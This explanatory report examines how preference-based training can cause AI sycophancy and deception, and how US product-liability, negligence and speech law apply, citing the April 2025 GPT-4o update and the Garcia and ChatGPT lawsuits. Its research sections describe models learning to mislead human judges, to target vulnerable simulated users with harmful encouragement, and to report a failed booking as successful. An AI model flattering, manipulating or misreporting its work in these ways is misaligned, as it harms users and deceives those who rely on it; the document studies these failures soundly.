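# Legal tools for harms caused by how an AI model is trained

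## What is a harm caused by a training method?

A training method is the data, objectives, reward signals and procedure that a developer uses to shape an AI model's behaviour before release. Some harms from AI systems result from the training method. For example, if a developer trains a model in a way that makes it flatter people, it will tend to do so in the developer's own chatbot and in the products of every deployer (a company that builds the model into a service or puts it to a particular use). Other harms result from later decisions, such as an instruction that one deployer wrote for one product, or what a user did with an answer. Courts and regulators need to tell these apart because a remedy aimed at the wrong decision leaves the behaviour in place.

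Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, has brought this question to court. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT until August 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. By then, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The chatbot did not necessarily cause these crises, and even where it contributed, its training may not be the reason.

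### How post-training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model from Meta that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced the right name, then continued with fragments of unrelated web text. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and it gives a model its manner and rules of conduct.

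*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic training recipe, which comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to respond to a request at all, but only by copying the examples.

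Next came the collection of preferences. The contractors looked at several answers to the same prompt and ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts. No company can have people rank every answer a model will ever write, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. A reward model gives each response a score, *r*. In the usual form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B:

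P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula predicts an even split between two responses with equal scores, and a win rate of about 73% for a response that scores one point higher than its rival. It has no separate term for truth or for the user's welfare. Accuracy raises the score only to the extent that the people ranking the answers notice and reward it, and flattery also raises the score if they reward it.

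In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Lambert puts it, the reward is at best a proxy for what they want. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the balance between reward and penalty as a setting for "optimization pressure". More pressure moves the model towards high scores and away from its starting point. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference-based fine-tuning. Many papers study whether and how it produces sycophancy.

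Two features of training bear on legal responsibility. First, somebody chose whose preferences would count. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Second, RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Developers also use methods that reward answers a computer can check, and other AI models often do the grading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects the result, so a person who blames "the training" may have to show what the weights were.

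### Four places where a harm can originate

The clearest published account of a fault in a training method concerns a harmless one. From late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread beyond that personality, as mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

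A harm can also originate in the finished model, as a fault that anyone can demonstrate by testing but that nobody has tied to a particular training choice. False statements are the familiar example. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an earlier model, gave false answers to about half of a set of short factual questions when it had no access to the web. Every trait of a model comes from its training in some sense, so the line between this category and the previous one depends partly on the evidence. It also depends on the complaint, because someone who objects that a developer released an unreliable model does not have to explain how it became unreliable.

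Deployment choices are the third origin. They include the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before every conversation), the memory of past chats, and filters on inputs and outputs. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update had added outdated instructions to the system for 16 hours. Its engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The company removed the outdated code and did not mention retraining the model.

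Finally, the user's own conduct may be the main cause of the harm. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create a report for the case. The witness decided to rely on the chatbot's text as expert evidence, whatever its quality.

A two-part test helps identify behaviour caused by the training method. The behaviour should persist when the same model runs in a different product with different instructions, and it should shrink if the developer changes only the training. On xAI's account, the Grok posts fail the first part because the behaviour came with particular instructions. The goblin references pass the test. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than the model before it, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's lasting remedy was to remove the reward signal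 and filter the training data, though it has not published figures for a model trained that way from the start.

The test needs care because a prompt can suppress a behaviour that came from training, so fixing the behaviour by changing the prompt does not prove that the prompt caused it. For example, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its coding product to avoid goblins, as a stopgap, because that model's training had begun before the company found the cause. The second part of the test is even harder for outsiders to apply, because they cannot retrain the model. For sycophancy, the nearest public evidence is the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On the company's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, the share of sycophantic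 responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These results are consistent with training being the cause, but GPT-5 was a new model that also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

A harm can also originate in both training and deployment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same questions, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before the question, imitating what a chatbot's memory feature might supply. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement where the user needed correcting, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. The profiles were synthetic, so the results do not measure effects on real users. They do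 suggest that a harm cannot always be assigned to training or deployment alone, because adding a profile is a deployment choice, but how strongly a model reacts to it depends on the model.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update involved new post-training. Teams tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

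On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that in combination they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

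Before launch, the warning signs were weak or OpenAI did not act on them. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. These tests drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly against the same kind of approval it had just added to the training, and a model that had learned to win approval would be likely to pass. The launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It later wrote that this was the wrong call.

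OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, in OpenAI's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on Tuesday and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

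Other accounts differ from OpenAI's on points that would matter to a court. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss that problem. They also reported a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to conversations users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, a deployment choice also contributed.

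The rollback is some evidence that the training method caused the behaviour, since the behaviour became less extreme when OpenAI went back to a model with different post-training. It does not show which of the combined changes was responsible. The restored version, which dated from late March, was also not a baseline free of sycophancy, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained available in some form for months. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring it, despite protests from users who preferred it to its colder successor.

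### Basic legal terms

Strict liability is liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the Judicial Council's standard jury instruction *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected, and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing harm. Misuse does not defeat the claim if it was reasonably foreseeable. A plaintiff suing over a sycophantic chatbot could therefore focus on how the chatbot behaved rather than on what its makers were thinking. The families suing over GPT-4o make claims of this kind, though whether such software counts as a product is contested.

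Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A companion instruction applies negligence to product design. The evidence concerns people and their decisions. In the April 2025 episode, it would include what OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy, why they had no test for it, and how they weighed the testers' doubts against the A/B results. A developer that took reasonable care could defeat a negligence claim and still lose under strict liability.

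Both of those are normally claims by injured people who want compensation. Public authorities can also seek penalties or orders that make a company change its conduct, often without proving that any particular person was hurt. These authorities include the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in the United States, and the European Commission and national regulators in the EU. Many can also demand internal documents before they decide whether to bring a case, which matters a good deal here because training methods are mostly secret. The Georgetown brief, by former chief technologists and advisers at US enforcement agencies, lists what they would want to know about the April update: what the company knew beforehand, who approved the release, how the model scored on internal measures, and what OpenAI told affected users afterwards.

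Causation is a separate element of a private claim, and a plaintiff who proves everything else can still lose on it. *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a California Supreme Court case, concerned a 12-year-old boy who drowned in a lake. The jury found that the defendants were negligent but that their negligence had not caused his death. It had been instructed to use the "but for" test, under which conduct is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The court disapproved that wording and preferred to ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. The change was limited because the "substantial factor" test generally includes the "but for" test.

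A defendant in a negligence case does not escape liability just because another person, condition or event also contributed to the harm, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) makes explicit. A developer therefore could not defeat a claim simply by pointing to a deployer's memory feature or the user's state of mind. However, a later act by someone else can relieve the original wrongdoer of liability as a "superseding cause" if both the act and its results were unforeseeable.

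In an ordinary product case, the plaintiff has to connect the product's behaviour to the injury. A plaintiff who blames a training method may also have to connect the training to that behaviour. Lawyers further distinguish general causation, proof that something can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, proof that it caused this person's harm. OpenAI could trace the goblins to its training because it had the reward scores, the training data and copies of the model from different points in training, whereas a plaintiff starts with a transcript of the conversation.

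## Does preference-based training cause sycophancy and deception?

Preference-based training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the preferences reward. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the training optimizes for high scores. In some experiments, preference-based training has also made models better at misleading people. Some sycophancy exists before this training starts. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers could train themselves, not from GPT-4o.

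### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

The Bradley–Terry formula links reward scores to the share of raters, p, who prefer response A to response B. Rearranged, it gives the gap between the two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model with the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β is the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimisation pressure. This problem has an exact solution:

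new probability of a response = starting probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the same solution but defines β the other way up, so that a large β means strong pressure.)

Suppose a user states something false, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, more than the correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.405/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.1, this factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98% of the time afterward.

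Four in ten raters chose the correction, yet the trained model almost never gives it. Training favours the answer that raters are more likely to prefer, rather than reproducing the mix of opinion among them. With β at 1, the same model would agree only 60% of the time. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, a β of 0.1 would cut agreement from 50% to under 2%.

This example assumes that there are only two possible answers, the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, training reaches the ideal solution, and no other reward signal opposes that preference. Real training falls short of the ideal solution, and OpenAI combines many signals. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false claim before this training. If it did so only once in 10,000 times, the same training would raise the rate to just 0.6%.

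A majority of raters favouring agreement also doesn't guarantee the effect, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones. For example, if raters favoured the agreeable answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average reward would favour correction.

### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in data that Anthropic had used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed a response's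 chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. However, in the formula above, with β at 0.1, even a 56% preference for a behavior would raise its frequency from 50% to about 92%. The raters also favored truthful answers, which counteracts the bias when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the exercise on three datasets and separated justified from unjustified agreement. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the results differed by dataset. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, the more agreeable response won far more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which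 samples raters in five countries to study diverse values, the less agreeable response won slightly more often, by 2.3 points. The results therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. This part of the study did not train a model on the data.

Reward models can share the bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, then scored different replies with the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the sycophantic reply, since the bare correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

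*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested public reward models on prompts containing a false belief, using 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the models rewarded correction more on most prompts.

### What happens when researchers change the training?

A simple way to test the effect of optimisation pressure is "best-of-N" sampling. The model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising N increases the pressure without retraining the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a larger N increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

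Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. The model already did both before this training began. The same reward model can therefore have different effects depending on the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm.

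Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a "but for" test in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish the training data and the version saved after each stage. Its preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO rests on the same mathematics, treating β × ln(new probability / starting probability) as the reward.

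Blank and colleagues asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with replies such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization.

They then looked for the cause in the preference data. For about half of it, OLMo's developers had used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected response. The large model happened to be 22.5 times more sycophantic than the small one on the same test. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts, responses and algorithm were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference.

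Those labels involved no human bias, and the data looked harmless. Preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones did. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most suspicious did not reduce the sycophancy. A developer checking this data for flattery would have found almost none, but testing the trained model would have revealed the problem. The experiment covered only factual questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (small by commercial standards), so its results may not extend to the emotional validation at issue in the GPT-4o cases.

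The instructions that AI graders follow can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of rules and another on rules favouring the opposite value. Models trained to favour the desirable values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained to favour the opposites. The desirable value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they tested another 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

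### Can training teach a model to mislead people?

A model can mislead people without intending to, and these experiments measure whether people end up with false beliefs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then paid people to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

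RLHF made the output more convincing but barely more accurate. The judges' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for question answering with a reward model trained on general human preferences, by 6.0 points with one trained for the task, and by 14.3 points for programming. The judges also became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF with the general reward model, they accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

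The time limits made errors easier to miss, so the result applies best to work that people cannot check thoroughly. The programming experiment rewarded passing two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. It shows what happens when a reward covers only some of what matters, even without a human bias towards flattery.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested training on user ratings in a simulation, months before OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had been through safety training and behaved well in most of their scenarios. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take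 drugs or commit violence to do so. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because admitting the error earned poor ratings.

In one version of the therapy scenario, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it mainly to them and behaved normally with the rest. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which suggests that average test results can miss harm to a small group of users. The simulation made the targeting fairly easy, though, because the researchers had written signs of gullibility or dependence into each vulnerable user's background. Real users may not reveal such traits so clearly.

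*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied a broader problem, indifference to whether a statement is true. Its tests included 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. RLHF significantly increased this indifference, as measured by behaviors such as empty rhetoric, unverified claims and "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. Prompting a model to reason step by step also increased some of these behaviors, so training was not the only influence.

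### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

One of the first studies of the subject complicated the case against RLHF. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questions from users who had described their own views. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's team found that large models agreed with the user even before post-training, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A later attempt to repeat the test on OpenAI's untuned models found little or no sycophancy.

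The strongest challenge to the claim that preference training causes sycophancy comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models after every stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of social sycophancy, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before any post-training, 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came from a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

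These results shift much of the blame from the raters to the developers who chose the earlier training data. Preference training may still be partly responsible, because commercial AI models that had been through it wrote a sizeable part of that data. Yang and colleagues could not measure how much sycophancy came from those models.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers by 3.3 points, while Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points. This apparent disagreement probably comes from differences in their tests. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate objections, including tailored justifications and citations, and the model already gave way to these about 60% of the time before DPO. Blank and colleagues used short challenges, which the model mostly resisted before DPO. On Tülu 3, both teams found that the original preference training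 slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings. They tested 13 versions of open models and separated two behaviours. When a prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", models shifted towards it even before post-training, and a claim by a professor generally moved them more than one by an unreliable stranger. When the user objected to an answer, models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept it, whereas every version with post-training gave way more often. Preference training was not always responsible, since in Tülu 3 the version after supervised fine-tuning gave way most and DPO reduced the problem.

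Post-training can change when a model is sycophantic without much changing its average sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked 30 open models through 741 saved versions. Each model was given a short moral account and a first verdict presented as its own, and the user then disagreed. In most cases the model already tended to yield before post-training, which raised or lowered the average probability of yielding by a median of only 0.11. But the questions on which a model yielded changed a great deal. In six models with published intermediate stages, the version saved after DPO predicted very well which questions the finished model would yield on, whereas the version before post-training predicted this poorly. Two models built from the same base could therefore have similar average scores but fail different users.

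How a model is deployed can also affect sycophancy, without any change to its training. Besides the effect of user profiles, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long personal conversation before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about two percentage points, even when the conversation was someone else's. A long technical conversation lowered it slightly.

### Training changes that reduce sycophancy

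The most direct remedy is to change the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the worked example above, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' preference and leave the model agreeing 50% of the time. The paper proves that such a penalty is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but it does not test one in a training run. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, and training may lead the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. OpenAI applied a similar idea commercially when it used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5.

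Developers can also change where the preferences come from. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Their evidence includes a second experiment on Tülu 3, whose original preference data came from various models. When they replaced those responses with the Qwen pairs, DPO more than doubled the model's sycophancy. Swapping the labels, as they did for OLMo 3, helps find the cause but is hardly a practical remedy, because it trains a model to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

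Another approach uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors change most early in a model's first training stage, which fits the evidence that sycophancy can begin before post-training. Lambert describes how developers can add a trait's vector during fine-tuning, which reduces the pressure on the model to acquire the trait itself, or use the vector to flag training examples likely to encourage the trait. Flagging may fail when the influence is spread thinly across the data, as it was in OLMo 3.

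Developers can also push the activity in the opposite direction while the model is running. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% as much in another. This method does not change the training, so every company that runs the model would have to apply the correction.

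Some safeguards made matters worse in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Adding ordinary safety data to training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some scenarios but led to subtler manipulation in others. A developer therefore needs to test for the specific harm after applying a remedy.

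### Which part of the training does each experiment isolate?

A biased rater, a faulty reward model or too much optimisation pressure can each produce the same flattering answer, but each involves different decisions by the developer. The experiments differ in how well they separate these causes.

| Experiment | What varied | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, human comparisons | Features of the responses people compared | Rater bias, without training a model |
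| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three datasets | Who rated the responses, and how | Rater bias, without training a model |
| Sharma and colleagues, 266 misconceptions | Truthful or sycophantic reply | Reward model |
| *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, best-of-N | Number of responses to choose from | Optimisation strength |
| Blank and colleagues, swapped labels | Which response in each pair was preferred | Direction of the preference, without human raters |
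| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, grading rules | Instructions to an AI grader | Reward signal |
| Wen and colleagues | Model before and after RLHF | Reward and optimisation together |
| Williams and colleagues | Share of vulnerable simulated users | Bias in user feedback |
| Yang and colleagues | Stage of training | When sycophancy appears, but not which component causes it |

The evidence for each step in the causal chain is therefore stronger than the evidence for the whole chain. None of these experiments trained two copies of the same model on sets of real human ratings that differed only in how much they favoured agreement. For GPT-4o, the equivalent experiment would repeat the April 2025 training without the thumbs-up signal and change nothing else.

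## Is a trained model a product, and is its training protected as speech?

US courts have not resolved either question. In the leading case, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties then settled. The same disputes are now before the California court handling the ChatGPT cases.

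A developer has three ways to end a claim before anyone examines how it trained the model. It can argue that a chatbot is a service and therefore not subject to strict liability, which applies only to products. It can invoke Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by others. It can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words. The product argument defeats only claims that require a product, so an ordinary negligence claim can survive it, but the other two arguments could defeat both kinds of claim.

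### What *Garcia* decided

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order decided which claims could go ahead, not whether the app caused the death.

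Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Conway cited cases in which courts refused to apply strict liability to a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and to the rulebooks of Dungeons & Dragons. But she also cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had struck a pedestrian. That court held that Lyft's app was a product because the claim concerned a distracting app, not any idea the app conveyed.

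Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. Some allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, including the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but the alleged design defects had made them possible.

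Most of those design features have nothing to do with training. A company can add an age check, for example, without changing the model. But a developer can produce human mannerisms through either training or standing instructions, and Conway did not need to decide which Character Technologies had used. According to the complaint, characters stuttered to convey nervousness, used sounds such as "Uhm", and often insisted that they were real people. Conway treated this pattern in the chatbot's language as a design feature, which helps a plaintiff who wants to argue that sycophancy is one too.

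Conway also allowed a claim that concerns the model more directly to proceed. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Character.AI's model had been "invented and initially built at Google". Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Conway wrote that using technology similar to Google's would not be enough on its own, but Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and computing infrastructure, and had identified the language model's human-like nature as the defect. The same theory could apply to a developer whose model misbehaves inside another company's app, provided the developer did more than supply a general idea.

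Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Character Technologies had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model convey ideas as games do. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the defence again later with more evidence.

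Commentators have read the order differently. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, presented the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product, but Conway's holding covered only the app, and only some claims about it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* understates the holding by calling the product question simply "open", since Conway answered it for the design claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly called the ruling on the First Amendment a "punt".

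The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The court had not reached the merits, as Mondaq notes, so the order remains one trial judge's preliminary view of Florida law. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### The social media cases

Conway's approach came partly from lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in California, asked whether each allegedly defective feature resembled a tangible object or an idea. She declined to decide whether Instagram or TikTok as a whole was a product. Under her test, age checks, parental controls and the process for deleting an account could all support product claims. Conway wrote that the ruling treated these functions as "analogizable to tangible personal property".

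A model's training is harder to divide into separate features than an app is. A company can remove a parental control without changing the rest of the app, but a reward signal affects everything the model writes. The goblin episode suggests that some trained traits can still count as features, since OpenAI could trace the habit to one reward.

In the parallel state litigation, *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl reached a different result on product liability. She rejected the strict liability claims because she did not accept that the platforms were products in the legal sense, but she let the negligence claim continue. She found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred that claim at the outset, since the plaintiffs alleged that features of the platforms were addictive regardless of the content displayed.

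K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, brought the first of the state cases to reach a jury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The verdict does not bind other courts on any question of law, but it shows that a jury may accept that a company designed software carelessly even after the judge has refused to call that software a product.

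### The ChatGPT cases

Plaintiffs filed the first ChatGPT suits in several California courts. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and recommended the San Francisco County Superior Court as the site. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including the family in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The order paused the cases, including any argument about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a trial judge took over.

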